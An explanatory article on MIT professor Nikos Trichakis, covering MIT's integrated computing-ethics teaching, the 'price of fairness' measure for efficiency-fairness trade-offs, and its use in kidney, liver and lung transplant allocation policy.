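# Nikos Trichakis on teaching computing ethics and designing fair algorithms

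## Trichakis's role at MIT and the case for teaching ethics inside technical courses

Nikos Trichakis is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He works in operations research, which uses mathematical models, simulation and optimization to make decisions, often about scarce resources. He also helps lead Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), a programme of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing that works across the university's departments. Much of his research deals with the conflict between efficiency and fairness. The plan that gets the most total benefit from donated organs, or from an airport's landing slots, may share that benefit in a way people find unfair. He and two co-authors named the benefit lost in correcting this the "price of fairness".

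Trichakis grew up in Greece in a family where "literally everyone was an engineer", as he told MIT News for *Rewriting the operating manual*. He studied electrical engineering at Aristotle University in Thessaloniki, took master's degrees at Stanford and Imperial College London, and finished his doctorate in 2011 at MIT, where he worked with the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Vivek Farias. His thesis, according to his web page, was called *Fairness in Operations: From Theory to Practice*. He taught at Harvard Business School until 2016 and then returned to MIT, which later gave him tenure.

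MIT started Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) in 2020. Its stated aim is to cultivate responsible "habits of mind and action" in people who make and deploy computing technologies (MIT School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences, *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*). SERC publishes case studies, runs a student prize and a scholars programme, develops teaching materials with faculty and has given research grants since 2024. Two associate deans usually lead it together. The pair named in 2022 were Caspar Hare, a philosopher, and Georgia Perakis, a Sloan professor (MIT News, *Caspar Hare, Georgia Perakis named associate deans of Social and Ethical Responsibilities*). Trichakis was interim associate dean by July 2024 and co-associate dean with Hare by June 2025. Hare's term ended that September, and the philosopher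 Brian Hedden joined Trichakis as co-associate dean on January 16, 2026.

### His statements as associate dean

Trichakis's public remarks in the role are short, and most of them accompany grant announcements. In July 2024 SERC made its first seed grants, which go to MIT researchers studying the social and ethical side of computing. Park (2024) reports in *Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices* that SERC received nearly 70 proposals and chose 16 projects, with funding of up to $100,000. Trichakis said he hoped the projects would "pave the way for larger endeavors". One of the grants went to Bertsimas and Trichakis himself, for work on kidney allocation. In the same announcement, Dan Huttenlocher, dean of the college, argues much more plainly for integration. He says ethical considerations should be "interwoven with technical aspects" of computing,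 but he is talking about the design and use of computing systems and does not mention courses.

The grant winners presented their work at a symposium in May 2025, where Trichakis said that SERC wanted to show the research and "invite the community to be part of the conversation" (MIT Alumni Association, *Bringing meaning into technology deployment*, 2025). In a second round that June, eight of over 65 proposals received grants of up to $75,000. Trichakis said that panels from all five schools and the college had reviewed the proposals, so the winners reflected what MIT "collectively considers" promising research (Diehl, *Second round of SERC seed grants awarded to MIT scholars*, 2025).

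His most direct statement about ethics and technical work dates from the next symposium, on April 30, 2026. *The crucial human component in computing and AI* (Diehl, 2026) quotes him as saying that SERC's mission is to help ensure that "ethical reflection and technical progress advance together", though he did not explain how. The third round of grants, in August 2026, drew over 70 proposals for eight awards of up to $92,000. *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers* (Diehl, 2026) quotes him taking the response as a sign of how deeply people at MIT care about the subject. Demand does seem steady, but there were half as many awards as in 2024, so a proposal's odds of being funded fell from roughly one in four to one in nine.

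Trichakis appears to have given no recorded talk or interview on how to teach ethics, and the courses he lists from his time on the faculty, up to spring 2024, are all in operations management and supply chains. SERC's teaching is much better documented than his views on teaching, but its best-known part was in place before he took office.

### What integrated teaching looks like: the machine learning labs

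Integrated ethics teaching puts ethical questions into the lectures, labs and problem sets of technical courses. SERC's clearest example is 6.036, MIT's introductory machine learning course, where computer scientist Jacob Andreas began the effort in fall 2019. According to an MIT News article, three students from the SERC Scholars programme then reviewed the weekly labs with the instructor, Leslie Kaelbling, and her teaching assistants. Serena Booth came from robotics, Marion Boulicault from philosophy, and Rodrigo Ochigame from the history and anthropology of science. They wrote examples and questions to fit each week's technical material and helped the teaching assistants plan how to lead conversations about race, gender and surveillance. More than 500 students took the course in spring 2021. Booth said most of them thought they had come for "the nuts and bolts of machine learning". The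 team tried to hold their attention by tying the social questions closely to the technical ones.

The second lab, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lab -- Features; Train / Test* (2021) reproduces in full, shows what that meant in practice. Students work in groups of up to three. They begin with how to evaluate a learning algorithm, then practise turning car data, food reviews and images of digits into numbers that a model can use. The last part is about loans. Women make up 30% of a lender's applicants but only 10% of the people it approves, even though the staff who read the applications cannot see anyone's gender. The students compare two definitions of a fair model:

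- **Group unaware:** the model takes no account of gender or race.
- **Demographic parity:** each group has the same share of the approvals as of the applications, so women should receive 30% of the approved loans.

If the lender approves a fraction *a* of all applicants, it approves women at a rate of *a* × 0.10/0.30, about 0.33*a*, and men at a rate of *a* × 0.90/0.70, about 1.29*a*. A woman is roughly a quarter as likely as a man to get a loan, even though the process meets the first definition with respect to gender. We can't tell why from these figures alone. The applicants may differ in income, for example, or other fields on the form may stand in for gender. But a student who has just learned to drop a column from a dataset can see from this example that dropping the gender column means choosing a definition of fairness.

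The groups then discuss what each definition misses, how they would implement and test it, and how to handle race as well as gender. They must explain their answers to a staff member before they get credit.

At the time of the MIT News article, SERC had worked with about 80 faculty members, and more than 2,100 students had encountered its material in a single year, about 500 of them in courses outside engineering and science. The associate deans then were Julie Shah, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, and David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science. Credit for the labs goes to Shah, Kaiser, the scholars and Kaelbling's staff. The course continues under a new number, and *6.390 Introduction to Machine Learning (Formerly 6.036)* (Kaelbling, Booth and colleagues, 2026) attaches a SERC question to every weekly lab.

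### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind such labs is roughly that the people who build a system decide, through their design choices, who gains and who loses from it, and that considering ethics after the system is built is too late, so people should learn ethics while they learn to build. Trichakis has endorsed the claim about timing, but the conclusion about teaching is SERC's.

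The claim that design choices create winners and losers is the easiest part to defend. Trichakis gives the example of an organ allocation system that maximizes the years of life gained. It might give each organ to the youngest possible recipient, which he told MIT News is "not going to be acceptable in practice". Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, argues more generally that an employer who installs a hiring algorithm has treated hiring as a classification problem, and that the algorithm will keep only what its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) captures. Dougherty, who teaches at the US Military Academy, extends this to the most abstract courses in the degree, arguing that choosing what a model leaves out is already a choice about values. This is persuasive for hiring and lending, but less so for a theorem about idealized computers, which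 has no winners or losers until someone builds on it.

The claim that builders make the choices is shakier. Kaiser says "it is not someone else's job to figure out the why", but in practice employers, clients and regulators make many of the decisions. In Trichakis's own work on organ allocation, the rules come from a national network and its committees. At the 2026 symposium, the political scientist Bailey Flanigan said the most important problem in AI alignment was the question of "who is entitled to govern" AI systems, according to MIT SHASS's copy of *The crucial human component in computing and AI*. In *WIP*, a 2026 paper on a new ethics course at the University of Michigan, Dexter, Wang and colleagues quote a student who wanted to know what to do "when our employer pushes us to do something we deem unethical". They also draw on earlier research by their co-author Aadarsh Padiyath, who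 found that students who expect to have little power at work tend to resist ethical dilemmas that leave power out. The loan exercise is open to this complaint, since it lets students weigh definitions of fairness that somebody else would choose in most banks.

Trichakis co-wrote *Can AI Fairly Decide Who Gets an Organ Transplant?* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) for *Harvard Business Review*. He and his co-authors observe that organizations now use AI and analytics to distribute organs, vaccines and other care, and that many "treat ethical considerations as an afterthought". They call this a mistake and want ethics in the work from the outset. A 2022 article he wrote with a different group has "Ethics-by-design" in its title. Transplant policy partly supports the idea, because a new national rule can take more than six months to write and years to put into effect, and patients die while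 they wait for a correction. But some harms only appear once a system is in use, so it still needs to be reviewed later.

The 2020 article is about how organizations should run projects, and an engineer could learn ethics in a separate philosophy seminar and still raise it on the first day of every project. The case for teaching ethics inside technical courses also depends on the claim that people apply ethics better in technical work if they learned it there. SERC's leaders have taken that position, and Shah said that ethics should be part of all areas of teaching at MIT, so that it becomes as relevant as the technical material. Dougherty recounts that Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, the model for many others, grew partly out of a sense that students did not reliably apply what they learned in separate courses to their technical work. Trichakis may well agree, since he now helps to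 run SERC, but that is an inference.

### Objections, and the case for separate courses

One practical worry is that few people who teach machine learning have trained in ethics. The 6.036 team struggled to write questions with no answer key and also had to coach the teaching assistants. MIT and Harvard both solve the problem by bringing in specialists, but this takes labour. When MIT News reported on the labs, four were good enough to publish and a new team was revising the other eight.

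Instructors also say they have no room in the syllabus. Dougherty replies that effective modules are short, usually one class session and sometimes less, and build on technical material the course already covers. Short modules are easier to schedule, but they give people who think ethics needs more time some grounds to object. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) describes embedded teaching as making the subject more relevant and engaging for students, but without giving them an overarching ethical framework to carry from one context to another.

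A deeper objection is that ethics taught inside a technical course may be reduced to what students can compute. The loan exercise turns fairness into two rules that a programmer could easily code. It does tell students that fairness is not strictly a matter of statistics and that using machine learning at all may be unjust in some settings. But its fullest warning, that attempts to formalize fairness can overlook deeper patterns of inequality, appears under "further food for thought" for groups waiting to see a member of staff, so many students probably skipped it.

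MIT's separate course, Ethics of Computing, has more time for ethics. Hare conceived it while he was associate dean of SERC, and it first ran in fall 2024, with the philosopher Brad Skow and the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama alternating lectures and sitting in on each other's. MIT Alumni Association's *Bridging philosophy and AI to explore computing ethics* (2025) describes a session on COMPAS, software that predicts whether people accused of crimes will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had reported that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend at twice the rate of white ones. Skow distinguished fair outcomes from fair procedures, introduced several conflicting criteria, and had the class spend the session on whether ProPublica's findings justify calling the software biased and dropping it. The loan lab raises a similar problem in a few paragraphs.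 Hedden now teaches the course with Manish Raghavan, who works in both Sloan and computer science, and the listing in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *C40 Ethics of Computing* includes alignment, privacy and the written "constitutions" that AI companies give their models. SERC's leaders have put effort into both formats, which suggests they do not see the two as competing.

Michigan's new course is even harder to classify as standalone or integrated. For about twenty-five years the university taught most of its computing ethics in a two-credit course for seniors, which the department came to see as outdated and too late in the degree. Dexter and colleagues piloted a replacement with about 20 students in each of two terms, and the department made it compulsory from fall 2026 for computer science majors in the engineering college, roughly 300 a term. It is a separate course, but students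 are meant to take it alongside intermediate programming courses. They study cases such as Microsoft's Xbox controller for gamers with disabilities and discrimination on Airbnb. The designers want technical and social reasoning to be "inseparable", as do advocates of integration. The University of Iowa also added a required computing ethics course in fall 2026.

Neither standalone ethics courses nor embedded ethics teaching is universal in the United States. Dougherty cites one review of 250 programs, 33% of which required a standalone ethics course, and another of 100 bachelor's programs, 55% of which required ethics in some form, including embedded teaching.

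### What the studies measured

Most of the evidence on integrated teaching is self-reported by students. In Harvard's pilot, 85% agreed that the ethics lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students look for jobs, repeats that figure. Interest is worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of how a student will act three years later under pressure from a deadline and a manager.

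The largest recent survey, reported in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025), did include questions about conduct. The researchers developed their questionnaire with 474 computing students and professionals in the United States and tested it on a second sample of 464. People who had taken a computing ethics or professionalism course felt better able to deal with ethical problems (a standardized coefficient of 0.30, where zero means no relationship) and had more faith that workplaces would respond to them (0.27). They were also somewhat more inclined to techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve any problem (0.17). Among people with industry experience who had run into an ethical problem at work, those with more confidence and more faith in their workplace were more likely to say they had acted on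 it. The researchers did not test whether people who had taken a course were more likely to report acting.

The techno-solutionism result only weakly supports the fear that ethics shrinks to computation. The study surveyed people only once, so those who already trusted technology may have been more likely to take the courses. Padiyath and colleagues also asked about completing a dedicated course, and they warn that their question may miss the effect of ethics embedded across a curriculum. If the finding counts against embedded teaching, it counts at least as much against separate courses, which are supposed to be the deeper option.

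*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* summarizes a 2023 comparison of students who had one embedded module in a term with students who had several. The first module had a reproducible benefit, but further modules in the same term did not raise students' confidence in their own ability. Scores fell between terms, and a module in a later term brought them back to the earlier level. This suggests that a department with four modules would do better to spread them over four terms than to put them all in one course.

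## Measuring what fairness costs so that the choice is explicit

MIT News points out that people would likely see the youngest-first plan in Trichakis's organ example as age discrimination. Any plan they accept will probably gain fewer life-years. Trichakis and his co-authors have developed ways to calculate how many fewer, so that whoever chooses the plan knows what they are giving up.

### The price of fairness

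Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis defined their measure in *The Price of Fairness* (2011):

price of fairness = (greatest possible total benefit − total benefit under the fair rule) ÷ greatest possible total benefit

A price of zero means that the fair rule loses none of the possible benefit, and a price of 25% means that it loses a quarter. The price depends on which rule counts as fair, and the 2011 paper covers two. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Proportional fairness, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, maximizes the sum of the logarithms of everyone's benefits, so doubling a small benefit adds as much to the sum as doubling a large one.

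Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, treat both rules as members of one family, alpha-fairness, which economists had studied since 1970. The planner picks a number α, zero or higher, and maximizes the sum of *u*^(1−α)/(1−α) over all parties, where *u* is a party's benefit. When α is 1, the planner maximizes the sum of the logarithms of *u* instead. When α is 0, the planner maximizes the total benefit. As α rises, extra benefit to parties who have little counts for relatively more, and the result moves towards max-min.

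Suppose that A and B share one unit of something divisible, and that A gains 10 from a whole unit while B gains 5.

| Rule | α | A's share | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total | Price of fairness | Price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0 | all | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| In between | 0.5 | 2/3 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 17% | 50% |
| Proportional fairness | 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25% | 25% |
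| In between | 2 | 0.41 | 4.14 | 2.93 | 7.07 | 29% | 12% |
| Max-min fairness | → ∞ | 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 33% | 0% |

Proportional fairness splits the unit equally because the 10 and the 5 only add constants to the logarithms, which don't affect the best split. Max-min fairness gives A the share *x* at which 10*x* = 5(1 − *x*), or one third. A loses two units of benefit for each unit B gains, so the total falls by one. The last column shows the "price of efficiency", a companion measure from the 2012 paper. It is how far the worst-off party falls below what max-min would have guaranteed, as a share of that guarantee.

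### How high the price can go

The 2011 paper also proves that the loss for *n* parties is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* under proportional fairness and 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² under max-min fairness. These bounds are about 9% and 11% for two parties, 47% and 67% for ten, and 81% and 96% for a hundred, so they guarantee little when there are many parties. The more general formula in the 2012 paper gives the same two bounds when α is 1 and when it tends to infinity.

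For A and B, the price of fairness is 25% under proportional fairness and 33% under max-min fairness, and both figures exceed the limits for two parties. The proofs of those limits assume that every party would get the same benefit in its own best case, but A's best case is 10 and B's is 5. Bertsimas and colleagues give a looser bound for unequal parties. When one of two parties has a best case twice the other's, the bound is 25% for proportional fairness, which A and B reach exactly, and 36% for max-min.

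The 2012 paper notes that planners commonly rescale benefits to make them comparable between people. If we measure A's and B's benefits as shares of their own best case, each gains 1 from the whole unit, every split gives a total benefit of 1, and the price of fairness is zero under any rule. Max-min now gives A half the unit, up from a third. Neither person's needs have changed, so a price of fairness means little unless we know how the benefits were measured.

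Even when every party could get the same maximum benefit, the price of fairness can be high if some need far more of the resource than others to get the same benefit. Suppose four people send data over a line of two links, each with a capacity of 1. One person needs only the first link, another needs only the second, and the other two need both. The efficient plan gives each link to the person who needs only that one, for a total of 2. Proportional fairness gives these two people 0.5 each and the other two 0.25 each, for a total of 1.5. The price is 25%, which is the limit for four parties.

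Bertsimas and colleagues use these bounds to help a manager choose α. Their chart for four parties suggests an α of about 1 for a manager who will accept a 20% loss of efficiency. That looks slightly too high, since the bound is 25% at an α of 1 and falls to 20% only when α is about 0.6. They also advise that a manager who wants an α above 2 might as well adopt max-min, because the further loss of efficiency is small, and that one who wants an α below 0.5 might as well ignore fairness.

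Their test case was air traffic. In bad weather the Federal Aviation Administration rations take-off and landing slots by the original schedule, which has a reputation for being fair. Other researchers had shown that optimization could cut total delay by close to 10%, but nobody had adopted their plans, partly because these ignored which airlines would gain. Bertsimas and colleagues applied their method to historical data for four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day. On two days of severe weather, minimizing total delay cut it by roughly 10%, but some airlines gained nothing. Max-min fairness gave every airline almost the same reduction, with a fairly small loss in the total reduction. Bertsimas and colleagues prefer to set α from the worst-case bounds rather than from past data, because airlines would argue over which days to include.

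### Kidneys and livers

In *Fairness, Efficiency and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013), the same three researchers designed a points system for allocating kidneys. It scores patients on factors such as waiting time and medical urgency, and offers each kidney to the patient with the most points. The policymaker chooses which factors earn points and which fairness constraints apply, such as a minimum share of transplants for a certain group.

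To find the points, the researchers use data on past patients and donor kidneys to calculate, with hindsight, which matches would have gained the most life-years within the constraints. The solution also shows how many life-years loosening each constraint slightly would add. The researchers use those values to adjust the worth of every possible match, then fit the points by regression so that the ranking follows the adjusted worth as closely as possible.

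They tested the result with the data and simulation tools that US policymakers themselves used. It gained 8% more life-years than a points system the policymakers had recently proposed, with the same factors and fairness constraints. The 8%, often the headline figure for this work, shows that the official proposal fell short of the efficient frontier, the set of policies in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. It doesn't measure the price of fairness, because better points would have helped patients without making the policy less fair, at least as the policymakers had defined fairness. The paper's finding that relaxing certain constraints could increase the gain in life-years by as much as 30% is closer to such a price.

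The main dispute over livers was about geography, because patients in some parts of the country had to become much sicker than others before they got a transplant. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019), a website that accompanies a 2020 paper with Trichakis, compares simulated policies by deaths, by how far and how long livers travel, and by how much patients' sickness at transplant varies between places. Plotting such results gives a trade-off curve, which shows policymakers how much equality they can gain for a given increase in transport. The researchers favoured continuous distribution, which ranks patients by one weighted score instead of sorting them into fixed classes and zones. They estimated that it would save 500 lives a year, and at a similar transport burden it also gave the most equal access across the country.

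Both the 8% and the 500 lives come from simulations, which cannot fully predict how doctors will respond to a new rule. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) describes a 2018 change to the US rules for allocating donor hearts, meant to help patients at high risk of dying on the waiting list, including those on short-term mechanical support for the heart. Use of that support then rose more at some hospitals than at others, and the change may have made access less equal.

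### Objections to the measure

A planner has to make a value judgment about what counts as benefit before calculating how much of it is lost by being fair. Counting life-years favours the young, while counting deaths on the waiting list favours the sickest. The planner also has to choose a measure of fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which three parties receive either 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 or 0.45, 0.55 and 0.72. The second allocation has a lower total and a lower minimum, but it scores as fairer on the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures of inequality. They instead measure fairness by the minimum any party receives, which is easy to interpret and always ranks the max-min allocation as the fairest.

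Liver policy has the same problem. In February 2020 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US allocation rules, replaced its regional boundaries with circles around the donor's hospital. One aim was to even out how sick patients were at transplant. According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* (2025), critics objected that a circle of 150 nautical miles takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region around Philadelphia but mostly thinly populated country around Salt Lake City. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* measures fairness by the ratio of available livers to waiting patients at each transplant centre, and finds that circles of a fixed size do not equalise this ratio. A committee that drew a trade-off curve for only one of these measures, sickness at transplant or livers per patient,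 could miss inequality in the other.

The word "price" also suggests that efficiency is the norm and that fairness is a departure from it that involves a loss. The price of efficiency is a good answer to this because it measures what is lost by choosing efficiency over fairness. In the example with A and B, choosing efficiency takes away everything that max-min would have guaranteed to B. Bertsimas and colleagues' reasons for equating efficiency with the total are less convincing. They point out that practitioners commonly use the total and that it is the only admissible criterion when the parties can compensate each other in cash. But nobody can use years from someone else's life to compensate a patient who dies waiting for a kidney.

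The default depends on the field. The aviation agency started from a rule that people thought fair, and the researchers measured the gain from departing from it. Kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing donors who don't match them, start instead from total benefit. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm report in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* that working exchanges maximize total benefit or come close to it, which disadvantages hard-to-match patients. They adapted the price of fairness to study how much helping those patients would reduce the total benefit.

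Some ethicists would not trade fairness against benefit at all. Robert Veatch, whom *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* calls a founder of medical ethics, ranked duties such as equal treatment above maximizing benefit. The 2013 kidney method can accommodate this view, because its constraints are firm limits and a policymaker who learns how much benefit a constraint gives up can still keep it. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) also relies on limits. Its model maximizes benefit after transplant, except that a patient at high risk of dying soon can't be passed over for a marginal or uncertain gain. Alpha-fairness fits Veatch's view less well, because at any finite α a gain to some people can make up for a loss to others.

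An α of 2 is also hard to explain to a transplant committee. Chen's *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* proposes a different way to combine the total with the position of the worst-off, controlled by a single number with a practical interpretation.

The most fundamental criticism comes from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who describes co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning as an "exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that statistical definitions of fairness show little about whether a whole system treats people justly. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending, he argues that readers could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge.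 A price of fairness has the same limitation, because it compares outcomes without giving patients a reason why someone else ranked higher or a way to appeal.

Past injustice is also difficult to fit into a formula. Narayanan's example is Amazon's 2016 choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, which the company said it based on cost and efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as White residents to live in the chosen areas. Narayanan thinks no formula can determine how much past injustice Amazon should repair, and that democratic politics should decide. Transplant medicine has a similar gap, since a patient who never reaches a waiting list gets no points under any allocation system. *Current Burden of and Geographic Disparities in Liver Mortality and Access to Liver Transplant* (2024) notes that more than 10% of Americans live in rural areas while most transplant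 centres are in cities, and links this uneven distribution to higher mortality.

Narayanan applies his argument to transplants. He says that algorithmic allocation has put utilitarian aims above other values, and that this "massive shift in medical ethics" happened without much public debate. His criticism applies only partly to Trichakis's work. The kidney method maximizes life-years, but within limits that a policymaker sets, and the researchers state openly what they are maximizing. The method is less suited to values that are hard to write as a constraint, such as the view that some patients are more deserving than others.

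### The case for stating the cost

Narayanan doesn't reject measurement, and part of his essay supports Trichakis's case. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, and that they discover what they care about only by choosing between actual policies. A trade-off curve lets them make that kind of choice, since every point on it is a policy with known results. Narayanan also praises a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool is good enough to identify the people who should be held before trial. Measuring the value of liberty in this way led to a more radical conclusion than most fairness audits reach.

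Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, argue most fully for weighing consequences openly. They estimated diabetes risk from a US health survey and recommended screening for anyone whose risk was above 1.5%. They then applied a common fairness rule, which is to withhold race and ethnicity from the model. Under that rule, nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a test that would probably have helped them, and about 9% of White patients had one that would probably do more harm than good. They accept that someone might still defend the rule on principle, for instance because using race in medicine encourages false beliefs about biology, and ask only that defenders acknowledge that it made both groups worse off.

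Their other example is closer to organ allocation because the budget is fixed. A city with equal numbers of Black and White defendants has $10,000 for rides to court, and Black defendants' rides cost more because they live farther away on average. Spending the money to maximize appearances produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of rides going to Black defendants. An even split produces 710. The price of fairness is therefore under 3%, which is useful to know before debating principles.

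When they put a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% picked the plan that kept the most people out of jail. The most common choice was to match the make-up of the population, and many people wanted to give Black residents more than a proportionate share. A larger test used online ads for food benefits in California, where enrolling as many people as possible conflicted with reaching a proportionate number of Spanish speakers. Digital Government Hub's *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* summarizes the results, including a national survey that found broad support for equity even if fewer people enrolled overall.

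This is decent evidence that the public does not treat the largest total as the obvious goal. It doesn't show how much of that total people would give up for fairness, especially as splitting the court rides evenly lowers it so little. The surveys were about rides and food benefits, and people may answer differently when a fairer rule means more deaths on a waiting list.

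## Involving stakeholders in the design of organ allocation rules

Surveys like these record what people think of options researchers have already picked. Trichakis and five co-authors want people to take part earlier, while the options are still open. Their paper *Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework that combines ethical theory, data modelling and stakeholders' views during policy design. Stakeholders are the people who decide on an algorithm, work with it or live with its results, such as patients, donor families, clinicians and regulators.

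US transplant committees have usually worked by trial and error. They draft a rule, simulate it, revise it and eventually publish a proposal for public comment. The last big overhaul of the kidney rules took about ten years and involved simulating well over 30 options. A patient who comments on a finished proposal can say that distance counts for too much, but can't see what would happen if it counted for less.

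In ethics-by-design, people first debate the outcomes they want, then use software to find the rule that comes closest. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe an interactive dashboard for this. In their example, a user asks for as few deaths as possible, a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles for donated lungs, and no drop in the transplant rate for young children. Within seconds, the dashboard returns a rule that meets these targets and cuts simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. If no rule can meet the targets, it finds one that misses them by as little as possible.

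The argument for this approach is that people have views about outcomes but little intuition about whether medical urgency deserves 25 points or 35. That seems right, and the approach also makes disagreements more concrete, because a surgeon who wants shorter flights has to say how many extra deaths would be acceptable in return.

### The lung redesign

According to *Negotiating Values* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), the OPTN's 2018 decision to move every organ to continuous distribution was a radical step after two decades of mostly incremental changes. The lung rules at the time sorted patients into classes, partly by whether their hospital lay within a fixed circle around the donor's. A patient just outside the circle could lose a lung to a less urgent patient just inside it. In 2019 Trichakis presented his and Bertsimas's research to the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the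 non-profit that ran the OPTN under a federal contract, and the two teams soon began working together (MIT Sloan press release, 2023).

The OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee chose six attributes and worked with UNOS to turn each into a rating between 0 and 1. A patient's score for a particular lung is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights add up to 100. These are the weights that the committee eventually chose:

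| Attribute | What earns points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | Being likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | Being likely to survive the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Age | Being under 18 | 20 |
| Biological disadvantage | A blood type, height or set of antibodies that rules out many donors | 15 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 |
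| Prior living donor | Having donated an organ | 5 |

Nobody can work out the effects of such weights by hand. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the national data, has a simulator that replays past donors and patients under a new rule, but it is too slow to test every combination of weights. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and ran each one through the simulator 20 times, using 3,326 lungs and 6,546 patients from 2009 to 2011. For each set they recorded averages for 47 outcomes, including deaths, flights and gaps in transplant rates between groups.

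They then trained a machine learning model for each outcome, so that it could predict the simulator's answer directly from the six weights. On sets of weights that the models had not seen, the predictions explained between 85% and 99% of the variation in the simulator's results. The models consist of straight-line pieces, which standard optimization software can search in seconds. For a set of weights *w* and a distance limit *D*, a typical problem is:

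minimize deaths(*w*), subject to distance(*w*) ≤ *D* and disparities(*w*) ≤ their current levels

Solving this for many values of *D* and plotting the results gives an approximate efficient frontier. The researchers can then check any promising set of weights in the real simulator.

### The committee's questions and who answered them

The committee wanted to know how much weight to give distance. The frontier bent at a weight of about 10%, where the median journey was about 175 nautical miles. Lowering the weight further made lungs travel farther but saved few additional patients, while deaths rose quickly at higher weights. The bend barely moved when the researchers measured transport by cost or by the share of organs that had to fly. SRTR found the same pattern when it tested weights of 10%, 15% and 20% on patients from 2018 and 2019, and the committee chose 10%.

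The committee also wanted children to keep their high level of access. UNOS had informally estimated that this would require a weight of 30% on being under 18. For each possible weight, the researchers used the optimizer to find the combination of other weights that would give children the fewest transplants. Even in this worst case, a weight of 10% preserved the current transplant rate for children under 12, and the rate levelled off at weights of 15% to 20%. The committee chose 20%, which left ten more percentage points for other factors than the informal estimate would have.

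A third analysis dealt with blood type. People with type O can receive organs only from type O donors, so extra points for hard-to-match blood types help them. But too many points would widen the gaps between blood groups. The committee used this analysis to justify giving blood type a low weight of 5%, which is a third of the points for biological disadvantage.

The hardest value judgment was how to balance the patients who would die soonest without a transplant against those who would live longest with one. The committee asked the researchers to fix the ratio of the two weights at either 1:1 or 2:1, rather than choosing it from a curve, and settled on equal weights. The previous score had counted expected survival on the waiting list twice as heavily as survival after a transplant, according to Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S.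 lung allocation policies*. The committee and UNOS also set the rating scales, which matter as much as the weights, before the optimization began. Shin and colleagues point out that a patient likely to survive a year or more on the list gets less than 10% of the urgency points, while one with only days to live gets them all.

The MIT team made recommendations, SRTR checked them, and the committee wrote the proposal, which went out for public comment in August 2021. The OPTN's board approved it that December, and it took effect on March 9, 2023.

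### Projected and observed results

The MIT simulations projected about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list, or 118 fewer over two years. SRTR's simulations, which used more recent patients, projected a reduction of about 40%. In the first year under the new rules, the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to OPTN (2024). The transplant rate rose by 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years.

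The 29% falls between the two projections, but unlike them, it includes people who left the list because they were too sick. It also compares one year with the next, and SRTR reports that the supply of donors also grew significantly, which would have helped patients under the old rules too. Six-month survival after a transplant was the same before and after the switch, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*.

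The results for fairness were more mixed. When the rules took effect, Trichakis said that the system was "projected to be more equitable across different blood groups". But the heart and lung transplant society ISHLT found that the initial scoring unintentionally put patients with type O blood at a disadvantage. The OPTN changed the blood-type points, and transplant rates for type O then rose. The effect on blood groups was one of the few questions that the researchers had studied in detail beforehand, so the problem counts seriously against the simulations, though monitoring caught it within 18 months.

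Women also still get fewer transplants than men, though the gap is much smaller than it was. HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men* summarizes a study of 6,878 candidates, in which women's adjusted transplant rate was 0.68 times men's in the year before the change and 0.84 times men's in the year after.

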